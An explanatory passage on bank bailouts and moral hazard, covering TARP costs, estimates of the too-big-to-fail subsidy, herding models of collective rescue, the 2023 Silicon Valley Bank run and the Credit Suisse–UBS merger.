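| Car industry | 80 | cost of 12 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | cost of 31 |
| Other programs | 20 | gain of 3 |
| Total | 444 | cost of 31 |

AIG appears here as a loss because CBO counts only TARP money. The U.S. Treasury reported a positive return of $22.7 billion in *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*, but it counted the whole commitment of $182.3 billion, including the Fed's loans and the shares the government received in exchange for them. The companies that bought assets from Bear Stearns and AIG also repaid their Fed loans in full, with interest.

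The rescues had a cost even if they made a profit, because taxpayers carried the risk of losses before anyone knew the outcome. Similarly, someone who insures a neighbor's house for nothing has given away a premium, even if the house never burns down. In April 2009, CBO expected TARP to cost $356 billion, according to the CRFB's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*.

Shareholders lost a good deal. Lehman's shareholders lost everything, and by January 2011 the government owned 92 percent of AIG's common stock. Citigroup's and Bank of America's shareholders kept their shares, though at much lower prices. Some chief executives lost their jobs, and almost no senior banker went to prison. The rescued firms' creditors fared best. They got their money back, and creditors decide how cheaply a bank can borrow.

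### How an expected rescue lowers interest rates

Suppose investors lend a bank $100 for a year and see a 2 percent chance that it will fail and lose them half their money. Their expected loss is $1, so they charge one percentage point more interest than on a safe loan. If they believe the government would rescue creditors in four out of five such failures, the expected loss falls to 20 cents and the extra interest to 0.2 percentage points. A bank with $500 billion of such debt then saves $4 billion a year in interest, although the government has not paid it anything.

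The guarantee also reduces how much a bank's borrowing costs rise when it takes more risk. If the bank adopts a strategy that doubles its chance of failure to 4 percent, lenders who expect no rescue raise their interest rate by one percentage point, which costs the bank $5 billion a year. Lenders who expect a rescue raise it by only 0.2 points, or $1 billion a year. A strategy that brings in an extra $3 billion a year is therefore profitable only if lenders expect a rescue. Moral hazard can thus arise even at a bank whose shareholders would lose everything if it failed.

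### Measuring the subsidy

Nobody can observe the interest rate a large bank would pay if its creditors expected no government help, so every estimate of what that expectation saves the bank needs a substitute for that rate. One substitute comes from credit ratings, because agencies have published separate ratings for a bank's own strength and its strength with government support. Researchers can look up how much less interest borrowers with the higher rating pay and multiply the difference in rates by the bank's debt. The result depends on the agencies' opinion of how likely the government is to help, which investors may not share.

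Another method compares the interest rates that large and small banks with similar risks pay to borrow. But a large bank's bonds are easier to sell and its business is more varied, so it might pay less even if no one expected the government to rescue it. The American Action Forum reviewed many such studies and found potential weaknesses in all of them.

Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, looked instead at what banks would pay to obtain the guarantee. In the merger boom of 1991–2004, buyers paid at least $15 billion extra for deals that made them large enough to be commonly considered too big to fail. They may have paid some of that premium because their managers wanted to run a bigger bank.

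Option prices allow a different test. A put option insures against a crash by paying out if a share falls below a set price. An investor can insure against a collapse in bank shares by buying a put on each bank or a single put on an index of all of them. The separate puts normally cost more, because they also pay when one bank collapses and the others do well. Bank shares tend to fall together in a crisis, so the two kinds of insurance should become more alike and the price gap should shrink. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) found in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* that the gap instead grew about fourfold in the crisis. For puts that pay only in a severe crash, their working paper reports that it rose from 0.8 to 3.8 cents per dollar insured.

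Kelly and colleagues attribute the price gap between put options on individual banks and those on a bank index to investors' expectation that the government would save the banking sector without saving every bank. Suppose two banks are worth 50 each, a put on each bank pays if its value falls below 30, and an index put pays if their total value falls below 60. If a crash takes both banks down to 20, the index put pays 20 and the separate puts also pay 20 in total. If the government instead keeps the total at 60, with one bank at 50 and the other at 10, the index put pays nothing but the put on the weaker bank still pays 20. In their 2011 working paper, Kelly and colleagues attributed as much as half of the financial sector's value during the crisis to this collective guarantee. That estimate comes from a model of rare disasters and is less certain than the price gap itself.

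*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) compares the largest American banks' borrowing costs before and after the crisis. If lenders charge a bank more when it is no closer to insolvency, they probably think a bailout is less likely. At the same insolvency risk, these banks paid roughly 170 percent more after the crisis for wholesale debt, which is money borrowed from large investors. In the example above, such an increase would raise the charge from 0.2 points to 0.54 and lower the implied chance of a rescue from 80 percent to 46. The Australian National University, where two of the three economists work, says the study found that the chance of such a bank getting no bailout if it became insolvent had more than doubled. If investors thought the banks were riskier after 2008 than the study's measure of insolvency risk shows, part of the increase reflects that risk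 rather than lower expectations of a bailout.

These estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The option study concerns shareholders and the whole sector at the height of the crisis, while Berndt and colleagues study what individual banks paid their creditors over two decades. The estimates also depend on the date, even when lenders' expectations of a rescue stay the same. If the chance of failure in the example rises from 2 to 10 percent, lenders who expect no rescue want five points, and lenders who expect a rescue in four cases out of five want one point. The bank's saving grows from $4 billion to $20 billion a year. A study that covers 2009 will therefore find a much larger subsidy than one that covers 2006.

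### Whether guarantees made banks take more risk

Cheap borrowing gives a bank a reason to take risks, but the guarantee could also make it more careful. A VoxEU column on German savings banks explains that a guarantee is valuable and a bank loses it by failing, so the bank may take fewer risks in order to keep it. Which effect is stronger cannot be settled by theory alone.

Germany's savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001 after a lawsuit, which offered a good test of how guarantees affect risk-taking. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, matched the banks with their borrowers and compared them with German banks that had never had the guarantee. Unlike the other banks, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. According to the working paper, the average borrower's Z-score, a measure of distance from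 bankruptcy, rose by 7.5 percent, the average loan shrank by 17.2 percent, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same reform. It attributes the savings banks' higher borrowing costs to their links with the Landesbanken, large regional public banks that had also lost their guarantees. Higher costs made the savings banks less valuable, and with less to lose they took more risk. Gropp and colleagues' result is more convincing on lending because of its loan records and comparison group, but the disagreement shows that removing a guarantee may not make a bank safer in every respect. The savings banks also differ from Citigroup in that most of them are small and their guarantee was a legal promise rather than a guess about what a government would do.

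Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared American banks that received public capital under TARP with other applicants. After receiving the money, banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within the same asset class. Capital rules often treat all assets in a class alike, so a loan to a shaky company may require no more capital than a loan to a sound one. The banks looked safer by the regulators' ratios while their shares became more volatile and their risk of default rose. In slides on an early version of the study, the average beta of TARP banks, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. Banks with weaker governance increased their risk more.

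The government chose which banks to help, and recipients may have differed from rejected applicants in ways that affected how much risk they were willing to take. The study also left out the largest banks, according to Esade's *Risky business*. That article describes later research by Del Viva and colleagues, which covers 1980 to 2014 and finds that the shares of bailed-out banks came to resemble lottery tickets. Evidence from German savings banks and small TARP recipients cannot establish how much extra risk the largest American banks took before 2008 because they expected a rescue.

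### The argument over the rescues

Bernanke defended the rescues by arguing that the failure of a giant firm would severely damage the economy. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008 and then became Treasury secretary, argued in his memoir that the moral course in a fire is to put it out, even if some of the arsonists escape. Since Continental's rescue, critics had answered such arguments by pointing to moral hazard and to the large banks' advantage over smaller competitors.

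Lehman's bankruptcy is the best evidence in defense of the rescues. It hurt money market investors and companies that had nothing to do with Lehman's decisions. But the damage it caused is hard to separate from the rest of the crisis, because AIG's losses on mortgage securities would have come to light anyway and house prices had been falling for some time.

The critics' case depends partly on timing. Lehman's borrowing had reached 39 times its equity, according to the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Too Big to Fail* (2010) hearing, but most of the growth came before the Bear Stearns rescue, so the rescue cannot have caused it. An older expectation of government support could have. Duffie writes that creditors lent to the largest firms at "razor thin" rates because they seemed to believe that the government would not let those firms fail. Such a belief is more plausible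 for commercial banks, which had Continental as a precedent, than for investment banks, which the Fed had not helped since the 1930s.

Bernanke agreed with much of the criticism. He told the commission that too-big-to-fail firms create severe moral hazard but that governments have strong short-run reasons to rescue them, which is the time inconsistency problem from the enforcer's perspective. In his written testimony, quoted on beSpacific, he added that simple declarations that the government will not help "will not be credible on their own".

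The terms of the rescues are harder to defend. Saving AIG's customers and trading partners did not obviously require paying in full the banks that had bought its swaps, which is in effect what happened. Bernanke answered that officials had only two legal options, to let such a firm go bankrupt or to pay all its creditors. The FDIC could take over a failing deposit-taking bank and impose losses on some of its creditors, but nobody had that power over AIG or Lehman.

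### Capital surcharges and loss-absorbing debt

Congress created a middle way in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Authorities could already take over a failing bank and make its owners and creditors bear the losses, a legal procedure called *resolution*. The act extended this procedure to other kinds of large financial firms. It required large banks to write "living wills" explaining how they could be wound up. It also barred the Fed from making emergency loans tailored to a single firm, as it had done for Bear Stearns and AIG.

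Regulators around the world also made the largest banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The international standard set this extra capital at 1 to 3.5 percent of a bank's risk-adjusted assets, with higher rates for banks whose failure would do more damage. This makes failure less likely and offsets some of the benefit of being large. Bernanke predicted in 2010 that such pressures would lead some firms to break up or shrink, but the very largest banks have kept growing, according to Federal Reserve History.

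A surcharge cannot help once losses exceed the capital, so the largest banks must also issue long-term debt that authorities can write down or turn into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 of deposits and short-term loans, 10 of this long-term debt and 10 of capital. If it loses 13, the owners lose their 10 and the bondholders lose 3. Authorities turn the remaining 7 of debt into shares, and the bondholders become the new owners. The bank still has assets of 87 to cover 80 of deposits and short-term loans, so it can stay open. The debt has to be long-term because short-term lenders would withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, as Continental's did.

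In American banking groups, the parent company issues this debt so that its bondholders can take losses while the subsidiary bank stays open. In the rescue of Continental, by contrast, the terms of the parent's bonds prevented the FDIC from putting capital directly into the bank, so the money had to pass through the parent and protected its bondholders.

Capital surcharges make bank failures less likely, and loss-absorbing debt lowers the public cost of letting a bank fail. But the authorities must still believe that the resolution procedure will work when a bank fails. If pension funds or other banks hold the bonds, writing them down spreads the losses to those institutions. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a merger for Credit Suisse rather than use the resolution plan they had prepared.

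The fall in expected bailouts that Berndt and colleagues measured suggests that creditors took the reforms seriously. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) notes that many people had feared the opposite, because the 2008 rescues might have led investors to expect more of them. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rules from the memory of Lehman, and the data end in 2022, before the next large failures. The chance of no bailout more than doubled, but it may have started low. If it rose from one in five to slightly more than two in five, creditors would still think a rescue more likely than not.

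## Silicon Valley Bank and the rescue of many banks at once

In March 2023 the American government protected every depositor at two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Quartz reported that the government had not treated either bank as systemically important until that weekend. But many other banks had the same weakness, and officials feared that their depositors would withdraw their money next. Organizations are *too many to fail* if each is small enough to close but the government has to rescue them when they fail together.

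### Why banks might choose to fail together

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, model a regulator dealing with failed banks. A bank is worth more to other bankers than to outside investors, who lack the skills to run it. If one bank fails, a surviving bank can buy it at a bargain by matching what outsiders would pay, and the sale costs the public less than a rescue. If all the banks fail at once, only outsiders can buy them. The regulator then compares the value lost in such a sale with the extra cost of a rescue, and the rescue is often cheaper.

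Bankers can foresee that a rescue is more likely when many banks fail at once. Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing. Their failures are independent if they lend to different industries, but if they lend to the same industry, either both fail or both survive. A rescue comes only if both fail, and it is worth 5 to each bank's owners. If only one fails, the other can buy it cheaply, which is worth x to the surviving bank's owners.

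| What happens to a bank | Chance with different risks | Chance with the same risk | Worth to its owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks survive | 81% | 90% | 0 |
| It survives and its rival fails | 9% | 0% | x |
| It fails and its rival survives | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 10% | 5 |

If the two banks take different risks, each gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.09x on average. If they take the same risk, each gets 0.10 × 5. The difference is 0.09 × (5 − x), so taking the same risk, which economists call herding, is better for the banks whenever x is below 5. If x is 3, for example, each gets 0.32 with different risks and 0.5 with the same risk. Herding doesn't make either bank more likely to fail, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would notice nothing wrong, but it raises the chance that both fail from 1 percent to 10 percent.

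The regulator would like to promise to liquidate both banks if they fail together. If the banks believed this, they would choose different risks, and the regulator would liquidate them in 1 percent of cases instead of rescuing them in 10 percent. The promise would be worth making even if liquidating a bank cost nearly ten times as much as rescuing it, with both costs measured relative to selling a failed bank to a surviving one. But once both banks have failed, the regulator saves money by rescuing them.

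A milder policy is to rescue the banks but take part of their shares. If x is 3, the state must take 40 percent of each bank to reduce the value of a rescue to the owners from 5 to 3. However, owners with too small a stake may prefer bad projects that benefit them privately. If they must keep 70 percent to run the bank properly, the state can take only 30 percent. A rescue is then worth 3.5 to them, so banks still gain by herding.

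Small banks have more reason to herd than large ones. A small bank cannot afford to buy a failed large bank, so it gains nothing by surviving alone, but it may be rescued if both fail. The large bank can buy the small one at a discount if only the small one fails. If liquidating the large bank would be costly enough, the regulator will rescue it whatever happens to the small bank. In the model, the small bank therefore tries to copy the large bank's risks, while the large bank tries to avoid sharing them.

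### Help that reaches everyone

Banks can have a reason to take the same risk even if none of them could buy a failed rival. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) studies banks that fund long-term investments with short-term debt and need new loans when a shock hits. The central bank can help them by cutting interest rates, but it cannot cut rates only for banks in trouble. The cut also lets firms that need no help borrow cheaply for poor projects, and it encourages the risky borrowing that leads to the next crisis. Much of this harm is the same whether the cut saves two banks or twenty.

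Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." For example, suppose there are ten banks, an interest rate cut costs society 30, and each bank it saves is worth 10 to society. The central bank will cut rates if eight banks have risky short-term debt, but not if only two do. Suppose this debt earns a bank an extra 2, but a shock with a one in ten chance of happening costs an indebted bank 30 without a cut and 5 with one. A bank that takes this risk alone expects to lose 1, while a bank that takes it along with seven others expects to gain 1.5.

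The government could instead pay troubled banks directly, but officials may not know which banks are in trouble, and healthy banks would take the money too. Low interest rates mainly help banks that need to borrow, so the authorities in the model always lower rates and add direct payments only when a crisis affects a large share of banks. Breaking up large banks does not solve this problem, because many small banks with the same exposure put the central bank in the same position.

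### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

American banks' shared exposure in 2023 began during the pandemic, when the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases greatly increased uninsured deposits (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025, *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*). Banks had few good opportunities to lend this money, so many bought Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities with more than three years to maturity.

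Such bonds carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 percent of its face value once similar bonds pay 4 percent. A bank that holds the bond for the full ten years still gets its face value, but if depositors want their money now, the bank has to sell at 80 percent. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than four percentage points in about a year, which lowered the value of bonds at banks across the country.

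Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets and many customers in the technology industry. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. The bank meant to reassure its depositors, but they withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, and it expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

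Signature Bank in New York, with $110 billion in assets and exposure to the crypto industry, lost 20 percent of its deposits on Friday, and the state closed it on Sunday. First Republic Bank was losing deposits too. Arseneau and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimate that up to $1.85 trillion of uninsured deposits were at risk at banks other than the very largest.

On Sunday evening the authorities announced two measures. The first let all depositors at the two banks, insured or not, get their money on Monday morning. It used the 1991 law's exception for systemic risk, which officials had first used in the 2008 crisis.

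The second measure was the Bank Term Funding Program, through which the Federal Reserve lent to banks for up to a year against the face value of their bonds. A bank could borrow $100 against a bond with a face value of $100 and a market value of $80. The discount window, the Federal Reserve's ordinary lending facility, would have lent at most $80. The program accepted only bonds that banks had owned on March 12, so a bank could not buy more at $80 and borrow $100 against them. The Treasury promised to cover up to $25 billion of the program's losses.

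The program lent to 1,804 institutions, about 95 percent of which had less than $10 billion in assets. Outstanding loans peaked at $168 billion in February 2024, and the last borrowers repaid theirs in March 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025), the program brought in about $9.04 billion in interest and fees and had no losses.

Some of the borrowing was not for emergencies. In late 2023 the program's interest rate fell below the rate the Federal Reserve paid banks on their deposits there. A bank could then borrow from the Federal Reserve, leave the money there and earn the difference. With a gap of half a percentage point, borrowing $1 billion would earn a bank $5 million a year. The Federal Reserve closed this gap for new loans in January 2024. The episode was a small example of Farhi and Tirole's difficulty, since help open to any sound bank also reached banks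 that did not need it.

Arseneau and colleagues conclude that the two measures together helped avert a systemic crisis, but say their effects are nearly impossible to separate. First Republic still failed. The FDIC (2023) and other agencies announced that eleven banks had deposited $30 billion there on March 16, but the bank kept losing customers, and the FDIC took it over on May 1.

### Who was spared and who paid

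The measures spared uninsured depositors and the owners of banks that had similar losses but had not yet failed. Those owners kept their shares, and the state took no stake in their banks in return for the loans. At the two failed banks, by contrast, shareholders and certain bondholders got no protection and senior managers lost their jobs, according to the official announcement, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023).

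Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company also tried to recover about $1.7 billion it had deposited there. At the trial in June 2026, the FDIC argued that executives had "gambled" with depositors' money, and the company replied that regulators were judging reasonable decisions with hindsight (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). The bank's former chief financial officer acknowledged that the bank had taken "excessive risks" by its own definition (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*). In August the judge found that managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety. The FDIC could therefore keep the money, which the company's creditors had hoped to receive (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*).

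Other banks paid for the protection of uninsured depositors. The FDIC estimated the cost at $16.3 billion in *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination*, the rule that set the charge. Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025) gives a later estimate of about $16.7 billion. Each bank paid 0.0336 percent a quarter on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, so a bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits owed about $34 million a quarter. The FDIC said in its fact sheet, *Final Rule on Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023), that this charged the banks that had benefited most. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the largest banks, disagreed and called the rule flawed in its letter *Special Assessment Collection* (2026).

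The lobby group had an interest in paying less, but the charge does create a bad incentive. It was based on uninsured deposits, not on how much a bank had bet on low interest rates. A bank that had carefully bought only short-term bonds paid at the same rate as one that had needed the Federal Reserve's help. In terms of the example, charging survivors for a rescue lowers x, the reward for surviving when others fail, which makes herding more attractive.

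In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the owners of failed banks gain from a rescue, but in 2023 they lost their investment, and the gains went to owners of similar banks that were still open. A bank could therefore profit from sharing a risk with others only if it was not among the first to fail. An older model by Penati and Protopapadakis, which Acharya and Yorulmazer discuss, fits the protection of depositors better. In it, the government covers uninsured depositors when many banks fail, so banks crowd into the same markets to attract deposits more cheaply.

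### Whether banks herd because they expect a rescue

There is good evidence that governments are more generous when many banks are in trouble. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair of 33 systemic banking crises between 1977 and 2002, in which authorities very rarely liquidated banks and creditors rarely lost money. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually looked for a private buyer and left the owners with the losses. Brown and Dinc found that governments in 21 emerging markets delayed closing or taking over a large failing bank if the country's other banks were also weak.

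It is much less certain that banks take similar risks for this reason. Before the debt crisis of 1982, American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to developing countries. This fits the prediction that small banks copy large ones, but the small banks may have thought the large ones knew the borrowers better. Managers may also copy each other to protect their reputations, since investors are more forgiving of a loss everyone has made.

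Another study found that American banks' exposures to market risks became more alike when the banks had little capital. This may be because banks near failure have the most to gain from a collective rescue, or because they were all cutting back on the same risky loans. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge they had no direct evidence linking rescue policies to herding.

Firms outside banking have also been rescued together. When Russia tightened credit in early 1992, firms stopped paying each other, and their unpaid bills grew almost ninetyfold in about five months. Sound firms could fail because others did not pay them, and the central bank roughly doubled its direct credit to clear the debts. Firms may have let the bills pile up partly because they expected a rescue, but many had no cash to pay with. Technology firms that borrow heavily to make the same bet could also come to depend on each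 other's survival.

The American banks' exposure in 2023 is easy to explain without assuming they hoped for a rescue. Many banks took in deposits at the same time, when there was little demand for loans. The judge's finding that Silicon Valley Bank's managers put yield ahead of safety also suggests an ordinary motive. Its uninsured depositors can hardly have been confident of a rescue, since they withdrew $42 billion in a day, but uninsured depositors have more reason to be confident now.

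Weak supervision also played a part. According to preliminary findings from a review in September 2026, a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the Federal Reserve's supervisors contributed to the bank's failure (Hill, 2026, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*). These problems may help explain why supervisors did not stop Silicon Valley Bank, but not why so many banks had bought the same kinds of bonds.

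### Making different risks pay

A regulator could charge banks for taking the same risks as other banks. In the example with x at 3, each bank gains 0.18 from herding, so a charge above that would stop it. But the regulator would have to know what a rescue is worth to the owners and which risks the banks share. Acharya and Yorulmazer assume that it cannot base rules on shared risks. Banks can share risks through joint loans to the same borrower, derivatives or loans to each other, and a regulator may notice the connection only in a crisis.

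Farhi and Tirole propose limiting banks' short-term debt or requiring them to hold enough liquid assets, which they can quickly turn into cash. Silicon Valley Bank shows the difficulty with requiring liquid assets. Treasury bonds are among the easiest assets to sell, but a bank that sells them after interest rates have risen may not get enough to pay its depositors. An earlier version of their paper, *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, also calls for monitoring the quality of the liquid assets. They suggest that, if regulation is costly, it should cover only the institutions that the authorities would be most tempted to rescue, but few people would have put Signature Bank on that list before March 2023.

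Another approach is to subsidize healthy banks to buy failed ones. In later work that Farhi and Tirole describe, Acharya and Yorulmazer compare this policy with rescuing the failed banks. The two have similar effects once a crisis has started, but the subsidy gives banks a reason to differ from one another beforehand. If it raised x from 3 to 6, banks would no longer gain by herding. However, the subsidy works only if some banks survive with enough money to buy the others. Each purchase also makes the buyer larger, so repeated purchases may reduce the too-many-to-fail problem but leave more banks that are too big to fail.

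The Bank Term Funding Program lent only to banks in sound financial condition, but it did little to reward those that had avoided the shared risk. It lent against the face value of bonds, which most helped the banks whose bonds had lost the most value. For every $100 of face value, a bank whose short-term bonds were still worth $99 could borrow $1 more than their market value, while a bank whose bonds were worth $80 could borrow $20 more. Lending only against market value would have avoided this, but it would have left out the banks whose depositors were most likely to run.

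Governments could also promise to protect deposits only up to a limit. Hoggarth, Jackson and Nier found that countries with explicit but limited deposit insurance were the least likely to have banking crises, and countries with unlimited insurance the most likely. Countries with no formal scheme fell in between, and most of them introduced blanket guarantees once a crisis began. The United States had a limit of $250,000 in March 2023, but officials waived it for two banks within a weekend.

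## Credit Suisse in March 2023

One week after American officials waived the deposit insurance limit for two regional banks, the Swiss government faced the failure of a much larger one. Credit Suisse was among the roughly thirty banks that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. Governments had spent more than a decade preparing for such a failure, so that shareholders and creditors would pay for it rather than taxpayers. The resolution plan for Credit Suisse was ready on Sunday, March 19, 2023, but that day the government announced that UBS, the bank's larger Swiss rival, would take it over instead.

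### The plan

A global bank usually consists of a parent company and many subsidiaries in different countries. If each country seized its local subsidiary, the group would break apart, so the rules written after 2008 favor a *single point of entry*, in which only the home regulator acts, and only on the parent. The regulator writes off the parent's shares and converts the parent's loss-absorbing debt into new shares, a step called a *bail-in*.

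Losses often arise in a subsidiary. So that the group can move these losses up to the parent, subsidiaries borrow from the parent on terms that let the debt absorb them. Suppose a New York subsidiary owes its parent 10 and loses 6 more than its own capital can cover. The parent cancels 6 of the debt, which keeps the subsidiary solvent, and the parent's shareholders and bondholders bear the loss.

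Credit Suisse's home regulator was the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). If a bail-in failed, FINMA would fall back on the Swiss emergency plan. Most of the group would go into insolvency, and only the Swiss subsidiary that ran essential services for the country would keep operating, at least until someone bought it.

FINMA began intensive meetings with foreign regulators in the summer of 2022, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. FINMA valued the bank in November 2022 and again in March 2023, and it cut the time needed to prepare a resolution to five days. It planned to convert all of the bail-in bonds, more than 50 billion Swiss francs of debt, into capital. (One franc was then worth slightly more than a dollar.) Converting only some of the bonds might have been enough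 to reopen the bank, but if its business then failed to recover, the new capital could have run out and left bankruptcy as the only option. With a full conversion, Credit Suisse would have opened on Monday with core capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-adjusted assets. The Swiss rules of 2012 had required the largest banks to hold 10 percent.

### From the withdrawals to the merger

Credit Suisse had already survived one run. In the first half of October 2022, after rumors on social media that it was insolvent, clients withdrew as much as CHF 12–15 billion a day. The bank held CHF 230 billion in liquid assets and met the withdrawals without help from the central bank.

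The second run came in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual report, and a leading shareholder publicly ruled out raising its stake. On Wednesday, March 15, clients began withdrawing money again, and the bank asked the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, for CHF 50 billion. That evening the central bank and FINMA said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday, FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

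The central bank normally lends only against collateral, and Credit Suisse had too little ready to pledge, according to Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators’ Power to Intervene* (2026). The government therefore used emergency law, starting with an ordinance on March 16, to allow larger loans with less protection for the lender. The emergency rules also let UBS and Credit Suisse merge without a vote by either bank's shareholders, because calling meetings would have taken too long.

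On Saturday morning foreign regulators received near-final documents for a bail-in. On Sunday UBS and Credit Suisse agreed to merge, on these terms:

- Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion.
- The central bank offered a further CHF 100 billion without collateral, though it would be repaid ahead of other creditors in a bankruptcy, and another CHF 100 billion that the government guaranteed. With the CHF 50 billion from Wednesday, the credit lines came to CHF 250 billion.
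- UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets, and the government would bear up to CHF 9 billion after that. If the losses had come to 11 billion, for example, the government would have paid 6 billion.
- FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds, a type of debt designed to absorb losses before other bonds do. Their face value was about CHF 16 billion, but they had been trading for only about CHF 5 billion in total on the Friday before.

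The main difference from the prepared plan was in who bore the losses.

| | Prepared bail-in | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive CHF 3 billion in UBS shares |
| AT1 bondholders | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Receive shares in place of their bonds | Keep their bonds |
| Government | Guarantees up to CHF 100 billion of loans | Guarantees the same loans, and up to CHF 9 billion of losses |

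The finance ministry also canceled outstanding bonuses for Credit Suisse's top managers and cut those of the next two levels by 50 and 25 percent.

The merger calmed the markets and took legal effect on June 12. By then Credit Suisse had repaid the government-guaranteed loans, and in August UBS gave up the CHF 9 billion loss guarantee without using it. The government earned CHF 200 million in fees, according to the Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a study commissioned by the finance ministry. The group thought that the guaranteed loans had carried little risk but that the government could well have lost money on the loss guarantee.

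### Why the authorities did not use the plan

The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that a resolution would have caused considerable economic damage. The government set out its reasons at length in the *Federal Council report on banking stability* (2024).

Its main reason was that a bail-in would not have won back the bank's clients. A bail-in creates capital, but Credit Suisse had enough capital until the end. Its clients were leaving because they no longer trusted its management. The restructuring plan largely repeated a strategy the bank had announced in the summer of 2022, which had not stopped the withdrawals. If clients had kept leaving on Monday, the parent company would have become insolvent and FINMA would have had to trigger the emergency plan.

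The official accounts differ on how much of the bank's leadership the plan would have replaced. The Federal Council writes that the plan would have brought in a new chair and a restructuring agent but that the executive board would have been the same on Monday morning. The Financial Stability Board writes that the bank would have had new management. A bail-in could reassure clients who distrusted the old leaders mainly by replacing them. If the plan would have kept the executive board, that was a serious weakness, but FINMA had had months to correct it.

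The authorities could in principle have given clients the same reassurance by selling Credit Suisse to UBS as part of a resolution. Shareholders and AT1 bondholders would then have lost everything, and the other bondholders might have borne part of the loss. The Financial Stability Board reports that the Swiss authorities had not planned for such a sale because of the bank's size and complexity, yet UBS agreed to buy the whole bank over a weekend. A sale within resolution would not have been simple, because the government would still have needed emergency law to override UBS's shareholders, but the lack of preparation ruled it out before anyone could compare it with the merger.

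A second reason was the fear that losses on so many bonds would spread panic just after several American banks had failed. The finance ministry and the central bank took this risk very seriously, but most of the people the Expert Group interviewed, who included foreign officials, thought it was much smaller. In July 2023, 13 large investors told the Financial Stability Board's reviewers that markets had expected a bail-in and had seen Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to the bank, though they were speaking with hindsight. The AT1 write-off unsettled investors, and authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union had to issue statements to reassure them. But those investors were upset partly because shareholders had been paid ahead of them, which would not have happened in a bail-in.

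American securities law was another obstacle. American investors held many of the bail-in bonds, and the law treats an exchange of bonds for shares as a sale of securities. The bank would have had to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, does not approve exemptions in advance. FINMA had a solution that it expected would comply, but the SEC's staff thought a bank would struggle to compile the necessary disclosures over a weekend. The merger also had to comply with American securities law, but UBS had almost three months to prepare its documents.

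Saving public money was not, by itself, a good argument for either the merger or a bail-in. The central bank would have had to lend large sums in every case, partly guaranteed by the government. The merger added the CHF 9 billion loss guarantee, while a failed bail-in could have led to much larger losses. The government had also considered taking ownership of Credit Suisse, but that would have made it responsible for all the risks of a global bank.

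The Financial Stability Board concluded that a bail-in was an "executable alternative" and that the international rules were sound. Its members had written those rules, so they had a reason to reach this conclusion, just as the Swiss government had a reason to defend its decision. The Expert Group, however, called it an open question whether the plan could have worked.

The plan may have influenced the negotiations even though it was never used. FINMA says it would have imposed a bail-in that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. If Credit Suisse's directors believed this, they had good reason to accept CHF 3 billion, since their shareholders would otherwise get nothing. UBS was in a stronger position because it could see that the authorities badly wanted a merger. It obtained the loss guarantee.

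### Years of milder sanctions

Credit Suisse lost its clients' trust over many years. It pleaded guilty to a crime in the United States in 2014. Its chief operating officer resigned over a spying scandal in 2019, and its chief executive left a few months later. In March 2021 it was caught up in the failures of the finance company Greensill and the investment firm Archegos, and that October it was fined over loans to Mozambique.

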